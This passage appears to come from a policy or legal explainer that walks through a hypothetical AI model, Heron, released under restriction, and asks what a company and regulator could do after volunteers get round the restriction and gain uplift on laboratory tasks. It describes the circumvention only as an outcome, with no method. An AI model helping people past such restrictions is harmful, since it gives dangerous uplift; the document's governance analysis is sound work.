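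The company chooses the restricted release. In September a university reports that volunteers using Heron got round the restriction and succeeded at laboratory tasks twice as often as volunteers working without the model. Under part 5, the company has 30 days to revise its analysis and reconsider its safeguards. It could tighten the restriction or withdraw the model, but the duty requires neither, so a regulator would need a separate power to compel either step. If the company had published Heron's weights in July, even that power would come too late.
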